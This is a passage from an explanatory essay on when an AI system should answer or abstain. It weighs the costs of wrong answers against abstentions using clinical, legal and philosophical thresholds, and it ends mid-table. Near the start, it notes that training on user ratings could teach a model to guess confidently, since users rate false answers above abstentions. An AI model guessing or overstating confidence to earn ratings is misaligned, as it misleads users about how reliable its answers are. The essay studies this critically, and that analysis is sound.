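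An abstention without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when the system abstained twice. When it abstained four times, the score rose only to 1.4, and that increase could be due to chance. Abstaining had no significant effect on people's overall rating of the system.

People also did not think that a system that sometimes abstained gave more accurate answers. They were right in this experiment, because half of the system's answers were false whether or not it sometimes abstained. But when a system does withhold its weakest answers, users may not realize that the answers it gives are more accurate as a result. Developers who train a model on users' ratings could also teach it to guess, because users rate false answers higher than abstentions.

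The harm from an abstention also depends on where the user turns next. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of AVA, an AI tool for policy and development research that can reply "I don't know." One user called such a reply "half of the answer", while another said repeated abstentions would send them to Google. If a search finds a reliable source, the user has lost a few minutes. If the user tries a chatbot that guesses, they may get the wrong answer anyway.

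Abstaining can also affect how people treat the AI's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it twice. Everyone received sound advice on the last two decisions. People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53% of that advice if the AI had abstained earlier and 38% if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted 68% after abstentions and 73% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

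The self-rated experts became less willing to accept advice when the AI advised on everything, and the abstentions seem to have prevented this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to lower mental effort, which these users reported when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The AI abstained at random and never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether abstentions would also make experts more willing to accept wrong advice.

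### The best abstention rate for a human and an AI together

An AI judged only on the questions it answers can look best when it never answers, because then it makes no mistakes. But someone still has to decide the cases it declines. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, propose counting the mistakes on every case, whoever decides it:

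joint error rate = (AI's errors on cases it answers + doctor's errors on cases it refers) / all cases

Suppose an AI and a doctor would each misread 15 of the same 100 scans if working alone, but often different ones. Grouping the scans by the AI's confidence gives these errors:

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| High | 30 | 3 | 4 |
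| Low | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The AI answers the scans it is surest about and refers the rest to the doctor.

| Scans the AI answers | AI's error rate on them | AI's errors | Doctor's errors | Joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 90 | 11% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 70 | 6% | 4 | 7 | **11** |
| 40 | 2.5% | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The AI's error rate keeps falling as it abstains more, but the AI and doctor together make the fewest errors when the AI answers 70 scans. If it answers fewer, it hands over scans that it reads better than the doctor does. The gain depends on the AI's resolution. If it referred scans at random, the expected total would be 15 errors however many it answered.

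The best abstention rate also depends on the doctor. If the doctor made twice as many errors in each group, total errors would come to 16 even if the AI referred only the ten scans it was least certain about, so the AI should answer everything. Even with the original doctor, referring 30 scans instead of 10 prevents only two more errors and takes three times as much of the doctor's time.

Konuk and colleagues found the same pattern in ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, which 66 doctors had assessed. Every combination of doctors and AI did better than either alone if the threshold was well chosen. In hospitals familiar to the AI, results were best when it answered 60% of scans with one method of estimating its confidence and 95% with another. With unfamiliar hospitals or ultrasound machines, the AI had to refer more scans to get the best results, so a threshold that works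 in one hospital may not work in another.

These calculations assume that a doctor reads a referred scan as well as any other, and the trial by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. If knowing that the AI had abstained led the doctor in the example to make one extra mistake in every ten referred scans, the total would be 14 errors whether the AI referred 10 scans or 30.

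## How should the stakes move the threshold, and who should set it?

High stakes call for a higher threshold only if a wrong answer would do much more harm than no answer. If giving no answer is also dangerous, an adviser may do best to answer even when quite unsure. Someone has to judge how bad each outcome would be, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether that is the expert's job.

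### When abstaining does harm

Chow's rule scored an abstention at zero. To allow for the harm that an abstention can do, let B be the benefit of a right answer, C the cost of a wrong one and A the cost of abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, while abstaining is worth −A. Answering is therefore better when

p > (C − A)/(B + C)

Suppose a nurse on a night shift asks an AI system for the dose of an unfamiliar drug. For the patient, a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer scores −19. If the nurse can phone a pharmacist, abstaining scores about 0, and the threshold is about 19/20, or 0.95. If no pharmacist is available and the patient would go untreated until morning, abstaining might score −5, and the threshold would be (19 − 5)/20, or 0.70. An AI that is 80% sure of the dose should therefore abstain when the nurse can phone a pharmacist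 and answer when the nurse can't.

In this example, each extra point of harm from silence lowers the threshold by 5 percentage points. If silence were as harmful as a wrong dose, the threshold would be zero and any answer with some chance of being right would be worth giving. Good help nearby raises the threshold. If a referral to the pharmacist is worth 0.8 points to the patient, A is −0.8 and the threshold is 0.99.

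Multiplying B, C and A by a thousand doesn't change the threshold, so the size of the stakes doesn't matter by itself. It also matters what the stakes depend on. *What's A(t) Stake?* (Baumann, 2024) distinguishes the stakes of events, knowledge and actions. A great deal may depend on whether a storm hits an island, but a wrong forecast does little extra harm if nobody there can leave or take shelter.

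### Thresholds that doctors already use

Doctors have used similar formulas for about fifty years. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient when no further test is available. If treating a healthy person does harm H and treating a sick one brings benefit G, the threshold is H/(H + G). The benefit includes preventing the harm the disease would do if untreated, so the threshold is low for dangerous diseases with safe treatments.

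Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added the option of a test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Doctors should withhold treatment below a "testing threshold" and treat without testing above a "test-treatment threshold". Between the two, they should test and follow the result, which is a form of deferral.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find these thresholds for tuberculosis. In a South African study, doctors said whether they would treat, test or do neither for each of a series of invented patients with HIV. The table gives the thresholds for hospital patients who might have tuberculosis outside the brain.

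| Patient's condition | Treat if no test is available | Use the test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Above 79.6% | From 8.2% to 97% |
| Unstable | Above 3.4% | From 0.08% to 23% |

If a patient has a 25% chance of tuberculosis, these thresholds imply that a positive test would raise it to about 94% and a negative test would lower it to about 4%. The doctor should treat a stable patient only if the test is positive, but should treat an unstable patient either way, because even 4% is above the treatment threshold for unstable patients.

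The thresholds are lower still when tuberculosis may have infected the lining of the brain. Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, report that almost everyone with this illness dies without treatment. The doctors' threshold was 51.4% for a very stable patient and about zero for a very unstable one. Boyles and colleagues also point out that the model considers one disease with one treatment, but these patients may instead have bacterial, viral or fungal meningitis. A chatbot asked about a headache has the same difficulty, because if it declines to name one cause, it still has to decide what to do about the others.

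Doctors' stated thresholds can be far from the calculated ones. Most doctors in the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed said they would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, but calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. A threshold of 2.5% means that missing a case is 39 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, while a threshold of 50% means that the two errors are equally bad.

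One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. In a small Rwandan study, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The doctors may also be considering things the calculation omits, such as crowded clinics. At a threshold of 2.5%, a doctor would treat 1,000 patients at that level of risk to reach 25 with the disease. De Rooij and colleagues note that doctors might not accept so many needless treatments.

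Some health authorities set the threshold for doctors. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells family doctors (GPs) when to refer patients who may have cancer. *Helping GPs make an early diagnosis of cancer*, its summary for doctors, says each GP sees only about eight new cases a year in 6,000 to 8,000 appointments. A GP who told every patient "it isn't cancer" would be right about 99.9% of the time but miss every case.

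NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), last updated in April 2026, bases most urgent referrals on a 3% risk that the symptoms come from cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5%. NICE chose the lower figure to improve diagnosis, after considering the financial cost and clinical downsides of more referrals. It accepts an unspecified lower risk for children. A 3% threshold implies that a missed referral is about 32 times as bad as a needless one.

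### Ten guilty people and one innocent

Criminal courts require much more certainty before they act. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

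But this threshold won't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, as DeKay (1996) explains in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*. Suppose a court tries 50 people who are 98% likely to be guilty and 50 who are 80% likely. Using the 0.91 threshold, it convicts one innocent person and acquits 40 guilty ones. The next year it tries 80 people who are 95% likely to be guilty and 20 who are 10% likely. Now it convicts four innocent people and acquits two guilty ones. The court has applied the same standard correctly in both years. DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to want a particular ratio of errors. A developer who aimed for ten abstentions per wrong answer would make a similar mistake.

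*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 American judges, nearly all from state courts. On average, they put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 90.1%, and two earlier surveys also found averages of about 90%. But individual judges disagree. In a survey from around 1970, about a third chose 80%, a third 90% or 95%, and a third 100%, which taken literally would make it impossible to convict anyone.

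The next table compares the thresholds of doctors and judges. The last column shows how bad acting wrongly would have to be, compared with wrongly holding back, for each threshold to be the best one.

| Decision | Threshold | Relative harm of acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Refer an adult for suspected cancer | 3% | 0.03 |
| Treat an unstable hospital patient for tuberculosis | 3.4% | 0.04 |
| Decide an ordinary civil case for the claimant | 54.4% | 1.2 |
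| End someone's parental rights | 73.4% | 2.8 |
| Treat a stable hospital patient for tuberculosis | 79.6% | 3.9 |
| Convict someone of a crime | 90.1% | 9.1 |

Doctors refer patients at a 3% chance of disease because missing a serious illness is the graver mistake, while judges convict at a 90% chance of guilt because convicting an innocent person is. The threshold for treating a stable tuberculosis patient is high partly because the doctor can wait and treat later.

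Judges disagree about whether to use such numbers. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, D.C. reversed a robbery finding against a juvenile because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The dissenting judge called attempts to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The number is also less reliable when the witness is poorly calibrated.

Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that American courts refuse to define reasonable doubt but quote exact ratios like Blackstone's. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, they propose calculating a threshold from those ratios and telling jurors what it is. Telling jurors the number might change verdicts. In a 1985 experiment with mock trials, students acquitted more often when the stated threshold was higher, while changing the legal wording made no difference.

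### From pub quizzes to emergencies

No institution has set comparable thresholds for most of the questions people ask AI systems. The formula can still give the threshold that follows from a particular view of the harms. The values of B, C and A in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Question or answer | B | C | A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub quiz question | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
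| A precedent to cite in court | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| "Your child's fever can wait until morning", with a nurse on call | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| "Take your child to hospital now", with a nurse on call | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| First aid for someone who has collapsed, with no phone signal | 1 | 4 | 3 | 20% |

The emergency has the lowest threshold, even though a life may depend on the answer, because doing nothing is nearly as dangerous as doing the wrong thing. Even a doubtful suggestion is therefore worth having. If the person could reach an ambulance service, A would fall to zero or below and the threshold would rise to at least 80%.

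The figure for the court precedent applies to a lawyer who will cite the case without looking it up. A lawyer who checks every case loses only a few minutes to a wrong answer, so C might be 0.5 and the threshold 33%. So the right threshold for the same question depends on what the user will do with the answer. The exact cost matters less, since doubling it from 9 points to 18 would raise the threshold only from 90% to 95%.

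### When one mistake is worse than the other

The two answers about the child's fever have different thresholds because the mistakes differ in how much harm they do. Suppose waiting with a serious illness does 100 points of harm, a needless trip to hospital does 2, and a call to the nurse does 1 whether or not the child is seriously ill. The table gives the average harm from each piece of advice at three levels of risk, with the lowest in bold.

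| Chance of serious illness | "Wait" | "Ask the nurse" | "Go now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.5** | 1 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5 | **1** | 1.9 |
| 60% | 60 | 1 | **0.8** |

An AI system advising a parent about an illness should say "wait" when the risk that the illness is serious is below 1%, say "go now" when the risk is above 50%, and send the parent to the nurse in between. A single confidence threshold would not work. With a threshold of 90%, the AI would say "wait" when it was 95% sure the illness was mild, even though a 5% risk calls for the nurse. It would also not say "go now" when it was 60% sure the illness was serious. Fingerprint examiners likewise seem to use separate thresholds for identifications and exclusions.

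If there is no nurse to call, the best advice is "go now" whenever the risk is above about 2%. At a risk of 5%, that advice is right even though 95 of every 100 trips would turn out to be unnecessary. But the AI shouldn't tell the parent that the child is seriously ill, because that is probably false. It can say "This is probably mild, but go to hospital in case it isn't", which keeps the estimate separate from the advice.

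### What miscalibration does to a threshold

Poor calibration does more harm when the stakes are higher. The average gain from answering instead of abstaining is

(B + C) × (p − t)

where p is the true probability of being right and t is the threshold. Suppose the AI says it is 95% sure of the nurse's drug dose, but answers like this are right only 80% of the time. With a pharmacist available, each such answer loses 20 × (0.80 − 0.95), or 3 points, compared with abstaining. With no pharmacist available, the threshold is 0.70 and each answer gains 2 points despite the overconfidence.

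The same overconfidence does far less damage in a pub quiz. An AI that is 35% sure of an answer would give it, and if such answers were right only 20% of the time, it would lose an average of 0.2 points on each. The AI's confidence is 15 percentage points too high in both examples, but the loss is 15 times as large in the hospital. Underconfidence also lowers the score. If the AI is 90% sure of a dose when such answers are right 97% of the time, it will defer to the pharmacist and miss out on an average of 0.4 points.

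A hospital that knows the AI's record can correct for overconfidence by raising the stated threshold. For example, if it needs 95% accuracy and the AI's answers at 99% confidence are right 95% of the time, it can set the threshold at 99%. This fails if even the most confident answers are too unreliable. Tetlock's political experts were right about 75% of the time when they called a forecast certain, so those forecasts would meet a 70% accuracy requirement but not a 95% one.

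High thresholds are also harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that an AI's answers are right at least 95% of the time, a tester needs about 59 answers in a row without a mistake. To show with the same confidence that they are right at least 99% of the time, the tester needs about 300. The test questions have to resemble the ones users will ask.

### Is it the expert's job to weigh the harms?

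The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid weighing harms. He starts from the claim that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

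Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is 99.9% likely to be free of active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet vaccinating pet monkeys but not for a doctor vaccinating children. If the scientist declares the batch safe, the doctor may take too great a risk, and if the scientist rejects it, the monkeys go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone whose stakes are lower.

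According to Jeffrey, the scientist can either report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide, or make a separate decision for each of them. Similarly, an AI system can say that it is 80% sure of a dose, or it can ask whether a pharmacist is available and then choose between answering and abstaining.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, which also requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, where physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable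 they are.

Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas notes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that even philosophers who wanted to keep values out of weighing evidence could not exclude them completely. Experts make many choices before they arrive at a probability, such as whether a smudged fingerprint is clear enough to use. Developers likewise choose which graded examples to use when calibrating an AI system. If few of those examples involve children, the system's stated 95% confidence may be accurate for adults but too high for children.

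Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of the defence is that advisers often have to fit an estimate into a fixed set of words or rounded numbers, and must then choose whether to risk overstating or understating it. Readers may still misunderstand the result. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but members of the public in a survey described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* took it to mean 65% to 75%.

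A frightened parent at midnight, like the hiker with the wild mushroom, may need a plain instruction such as "go now" instead of a probability. The system's designers have to decide when it should give such an instruction.

### Truth, error and what counts as knowing

Scoring an abstention at zero is a value judgement too. In *The Will to Believe* (1897), the American philosopher William James argued that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but also miss every truth. In a passage reprinted in Broadview Press' *The True and the Useful* (2011), he says that people who oppose holding religious beliefs without sufficient evidence are also guided by passion, because they let their fear of error outweigh their hope of truth.

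In the formula, B reflects how much we care about truth and C how much we fear error. James was defending people's right to take their own risks, but an adviser takes risks with other people's health or money. His argument supports users who want to choose their own threshold more than it supports an AI company that wants its chatbot to be bold.

More recently, philosophers have disagreed about whether the stakes affect what a person knows. *Pragmatic Encroachment* (Lloyd, 2026) gives the example of someone who makes two sandwiches that look almost the same and puts the nut-free one on the right. Ordinarily we would say this person knows which is which. Then a guest arrives with a severe peanut allergy. According to the view called pragmatic encroachment, the host may no longer know that the sandwich on the right is nut-free, although the evidence hasn't changed.

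The main argument has three steps:

1. If you know something, you may act as if it is true.
2. The host may not hand over the sandwich without checking.
3. Therefore the host doesn't know that it is nut-free.

Evidentialists, who think that only evidence determines what we should believe, reply that the host still knows and that only the right action has changed. Others reject the first step. In *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, Kim (2017) describes a surgeon who has studied the chart and knows that the left kidney is the one to remove, but who could still reasonably check again before operating. The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggests instead that people in such cases may know something without knowing that they know it, and that we judge this more harshly when the stakes are high. Kim reports that experiments on how ordinary people use the word "know" had not settled the matter.

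*Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value* argues that stakes can affect how people form beliefs and carry out an inquiry, but not the standard for knowledge. On this view, the allergy gives the host a reason to look for more evidence, but the host still knows what they knew before.

Both sides agree that the host should check, but they disagree about whether "I don't know" would be true. If the host still knows, saying "I don't know" would be misleading and would withhold useful information. An AI system can avoid the problem by saying "It's probably the one on the right, but check before anyone eats it." This is accurate on either view and gives the host more information than just abstaining would.

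### Users, deployers and regulators

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty in a test of AI systems might reflect the likely harm in real life, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The thresholds they want tests to state can therefore be arbitrary or even random, and a single model could still be the best at all of them. Stating thresholds makes tests fairer, but an AI system that answers real questions needs a threshold that suits the people affected.

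Users often know their own situation best. A nurse knows whether a pharmacist is available, and a lawyer knows whether they will have time to check a citation. But few people can say what probability they require, and some would choose badly because they overestimate how reliable the AI is. They may find it easier to answer a question such as "Can you check this before you use it?" The person asking may also not be the person at risk. A host in a hurry might accept a 90% chance that a sandwich is nut-free, but a guest with a nut allergy probably would not.

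The organisations that deploy AI systems, such as hospitals and law firms, can set a threshold for each use and compare it with the system's record. They can also apply it outside the model, which helps because some models respond weakly to thresholds stated in the prompt. But an organisation may not lose as much from an error as its users do, or may lose more. Suppose a patient loses 19 points from a wrong dose, while the company that sells the AI loses only 1, in reputation. If a correct answer gains each of them 1 point and abstaining scores 0, the best threshold is 0.95 for the patient and 0.5 for the company.

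Legal liability can push the company the other way. If it has to pay for all the harm from wrong answers but none of the harm from abstaining, it will prefer a threshold of 0.95 even when no pharmacist is available and 0.70 would be better for the patient. A company that tracks only the complaints it receives may not notice the harm from abstaining, since it may not see what users do afterward, and patients who got no answer may never learn that the AI could have helped.

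Regulators can take account of people who are neither users nor customers, and can make companies apply the same standard. Their rules also let everyone know in advance who will bear the risk of error. DeKay quotes the US Supreme Court giving this as a reason to set standards of proof before trial, not case by case. But regulators face the problem Jeffrey described, that one threshold can't suit every use. For example, a rule that AI systems must be 95% sure before giving any drug dose would protect patients if their nurse can phone a pharmacist but harm them otherwise.

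NICE's cancer guideline avoids some of this rigidity. A group that included six family doctors, a retired one and a professor of primary care diagnostics agreed on the 3% figure, and NICE published both the figure and the reasons for it. The threshold applies to urgent referrals but not to tests that family doctors can easily do themselves, where a false alarm is less serious. Doctors must take the guideline into account, but they can depart from it to suit a patient's needs and values. A regulator could set thresholds for AI systems in a similar way, with different figures for different uses, and let hospitals lower them when no other help is available.

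## Is human expert performance the right target?

Setting an abstention threshold based on the stakes requires estimating how much harm wrong answers and abstentions cause. A simpler rule would require an AI system to do at least as well as the human experts who already answer the same kinds of questions.

Suppose a hospital's advice line gets 100 questions a day about medicines. Its pharmacists answer 80 of them, 8 wrongly, and refer the other 20 to a specialist. If an AI system replaced them and matched those numbers, patients would be no worse off, as long as its mistakes were no more serious. The hospital could check this without deciding how bad a mistake is compared with a referral. If the AI also worked at night, patients would be better off.

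The pharmacists' record is also some evidence of which risks people accept, since patients and courts have tolerated such mistakes for generations. But people may have tolerated them because they didn't know how common the mistakes were or had nobody better to ask. They may also judge machines differently. In the first experiment in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people blamed an automated vehicle more than a human driver for the same accident in five of six cases. In the sixth, they blamed the human driver more, because they thought a human was more likely to have seen the accident coming. Blame seems to depend on what people expect machines and humans to be able to do.

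Courts also use a human standard. In negligence cases, Lawfare explains, they usually ask whether someone took the care that a "reasonably prudent person" would have taken. Under the Bolam rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts as proper. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers applying this rule to AI developers. But common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case in which the court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one.

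Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In its consultation on those principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes setting the standard no higher than that. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could make the roads safer.

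Delaying the release of an AI can lead to many additional mistakes. Suppose human advisers make 100 serious mistakes a year, an AI available now would make 80, and a better one available in two years would make 50. Releasing the first AI now and replacing it after two years leads to 560 serious mistakes over ten years, compared with 600 if people rely on human advisers until the better AI is ready. But if the company stops improving its AI once it passes the human baseline, the total is 800. A human baseline therefore works better if it rises over time.

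### Which human?

An average driver is a weak standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. The British consultation treats "careful and competent" drivers as better than average, but Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied public attitudes for the transport department, report that the phrase lacks a clear definition. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the driverless taxi company Waymo also compares its software with an imaginary human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road.

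Professionals also differ widely. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied more than 4 million possible pneumonia cases in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* and estimated that skill can explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses. According to SIEPR, the Stanford research institute where two of the researchers are senior fellows, skill also accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

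The less skilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia on weaker signs, and Chan and colleagues suggest they were right to. If missing pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, a radiologist who can't tell faint cases from healthy lungs has to flag both. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 X-rays, 10 of which show pneumonia, and a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Both should diagnose pneumonia whenever the probability is above 1/11, about 9%.

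| | Skilled radiologist | Less skilled radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, by chance of pneumonia | 10 at 90%, 90 at 1.1% | 10 at 50%, 30 at 10%, 60 at 3.3% |
| Diagnoses of pneumonia | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1 | 32 |
| Missed cases | 1 | 2 |
| Total harm | 11 | 52 |

If the hospital limited the less skilled radiologist to 10 diagnoses, the radiologist would have 5 false alarms and 5 missed cases, raising the total harm to 55. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* likewise warns that enforcing uniform diagnosis rates could make outcomes worse. Telling an AI system to abstain as often as a typical doctor could do the same. Supporters of a human baseline can avoid this problem by comparing the harm that results from each adviser's decisions instead of how often each adviser abstains.

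Whoever sets the standard must also choose whether to compare the AI with a generalist or a specialist. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the law of agency supports holding an AI built for one field to a higher standard than a general-purpose one, much as patients expect more of a dermatologist than of a family doctor. But it warns that this could discourage large companies from building specialist systems. People would then ask a general chatbot about their rashes, and it would be held to a lower standard. Basing the standard on the question, whichever product answers it, would remove that reason not to build specialist systems.

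### Copying the experts' faults

Experts are often least calibrated on hard cases. The physicians in Meyer and colleagues' study were right on 6% of the harder cases, but they were almost as confident about them as about the easier ones. An AI trained to match their confidence would learn to sound almost as sure on hard cases, where patients most need a warning.

A human baseline need not have this effect if it is only a minimum, because an AI can do better. But an overall minimum can still hide the fault. If 90 of every 100 test cases are easy, an AI could match the physicians' total errors while answering the 10 hard ones just as overconfidently as the physicians do. Testers should therefore report results on hard cases separately and require an AI to do more than match the physicians on them.

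Doctors also defer for reasons other than doubt. In *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims*, a survey of 1,797 physicians in Egypt, 86.8% admitted making unnecessary referrals. Those who had faced malpractice claims scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale of defensive practice. *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* (Ortashi, Virdee and colleagues, 2013) found that 78% of its 204 respondents practised defensive medicine in some form. Neither survey measures what share of a doctor's referrals are defensive, so they don't show how far to adjust a doctor's abstention rate.

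Concern for reputation pushes experts the other way. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) uses a mathematical model to explain why experts bluff. Suppose half of all experts are competent, and half of all questions have an answer that a competent expert can find. Incompetent experts never know the answer. If 100 honest experts each get a question, 25 give the right answer and 75 say "I don't know", of whom 25 are competent. A client who hears "I don't know" should think there is a one in three chance that the expert is competent.

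If an expert guesses and happens to be right, the client becomes certain that the expert is competent. A wrong guess shows only that the expert didn't know the answer, so the client still puts the chance that they are competent at one in three. Guessing can therefore improve the expert's reputation but can't damage it, even if the client checks every answer.

Backus and Little found that checking whether a question could be answered at all gives experts a reason to admit that they don't know. Competent experts recognise an unanswerable question, so an expert who answers one looks incompetent. Tests with unanswerable questions, such as AbstentionBench, can create a similar incentive for AI systems.

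Researchers can reduce the pressure from lawsuits and clients by testing experts anonymously. The results would show more clearly what experts know. But they would not show how experts behave at work, so they would be weaker evidence of the risks that society accepts.

### One mistake, 10,000 times

An AI system that is wrong about whether two medicines are safe together may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Evans and colleagues (2021) point out in *Truthful AI* that a single system can reach millions of people. Suppose 10,000 patients ask about the two medicines. They could ask separate doctors, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, or they could all get the same answer from an AI, with a 1% chance that it is wrong.

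| | Separate doctors | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 995 |
| Chance of no wrong answers | Almost zero | 99% |
| Chance of 10,000 wrong answers | Almost zero | 1% |

The difference remains when patients ask many different questions. If 100 such questions were each asked by 10,000 patients, both the doctors and the AI would average 10,000 wrong answers in a million. The doctors' total would nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300. The AI would have a 37% chance of making no mistakes and an 8% chance of giving at least 30,000 wrong answers.

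If the harm adds up from patient to patient, this wider spread doesn't change the threshold for answering. The threshold rises if many mistakes at once are worse than the same number spread over years, for example because poisoned patients fill the local hospitals. If a wrong answer normally loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%, but if it loses 27 when thousands of people get it in the same week, the threshold rises to 96%.

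Shared mistakes also make a second opinion less useful. A patient's sister who asks the same chatbot will probably get the same answer, and a different chatbot may agree because its developers used similar training data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found evidence that humans can help when models agree. In a chest X-ray task, doctors did not outperform the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and added substantial value on cases where several models agreed.

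Doctors' errors are not fully independent either, since many learned from the same textbooks. And a company can correct an AI's mistake for everyone at once, while someone would have to correct the doctors one by one. In the example with one question, if the company fixed any wrong answer after 500 patients had asked, the expected number of wrong answers would fall from 100 to 5. People who responded to the British government's call for evidence listed such shared learning as an advantage specific to self-driving vehicles.

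The advantage depends on someone noticing the mistake. Patients who get bad advice may never learn that it was bad, so the AI could repeat it for years. A company that claims its AI matches human experts should therefore also show how quickly it finds and fixes repeated errors.

### Missing cues and missing experts

The same wrong answer can do more harm coming from an AI than from a person, because listeners have less reason to doubt it. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer notes that people can reveal their doubt by furrowing their brow or answering slowly, while an AI gives fewer such cues. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) adds that chatbots' basic design still encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct.

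Suppose a pharmacist and an AI each give 10 wrong answers. Callers check 5 of the pharmacist's because the pharmacist hesitated, but only 1 of the AI's. That leaves 5 unchecked mistakes from the pharmacist and 9 from the AI. If callers kept checking a tenth of the AI's mistakes, the AI would have to cut its wrong answers from 10 to between 5 and 6 to do no more harm than the pharmacist.

Developers can supply the missing cue by showing how sure the system is. *Acting with AI* (2026) likens concealing uncertainty to negligent misrepresentation, which would make showing it close to a legal duty. A confidence score from a well-calibrated system could even be a better guide than a person's expression, since eyewitnesses can look very sure when they are mistaken.

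A human standard is too strict for some users because they have no expert to ask. Suppose doctors answer a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time, an AI 80% and people on their own 50%. Someone who would otherwise have guessed gains 30 percentage points in accuracy by asking the AI, and someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor loses 10. Requiring the AI to match doctors would withhold its answers from everyone, even though they would improve accuracy overall as long as fewer than three quarters of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor.

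But the AI can change how many people see doctors. A health service might close a rural clinic because patients can now ask a chatbot, and those patients would get worse answers than before. Comparing the AI with no expert is fair only for people who would have no expert even without the AI.

### Four targets for the same 100 questions

The same AI can meet one target and fail another. Suppose the hospital with the advice line asks its pharmacists for a best guess on all 100 questions, including the 20 they would refer. It then gives the same questions to an AI system that answers whenever its stated confidence is at least 90%.

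| | Questions | Wrong | Accuracy | AI's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists, surest | 40 | 1 | 97.5% | – |
| Pharmacists, less sure | 40 | 7 | 82.5% | – |
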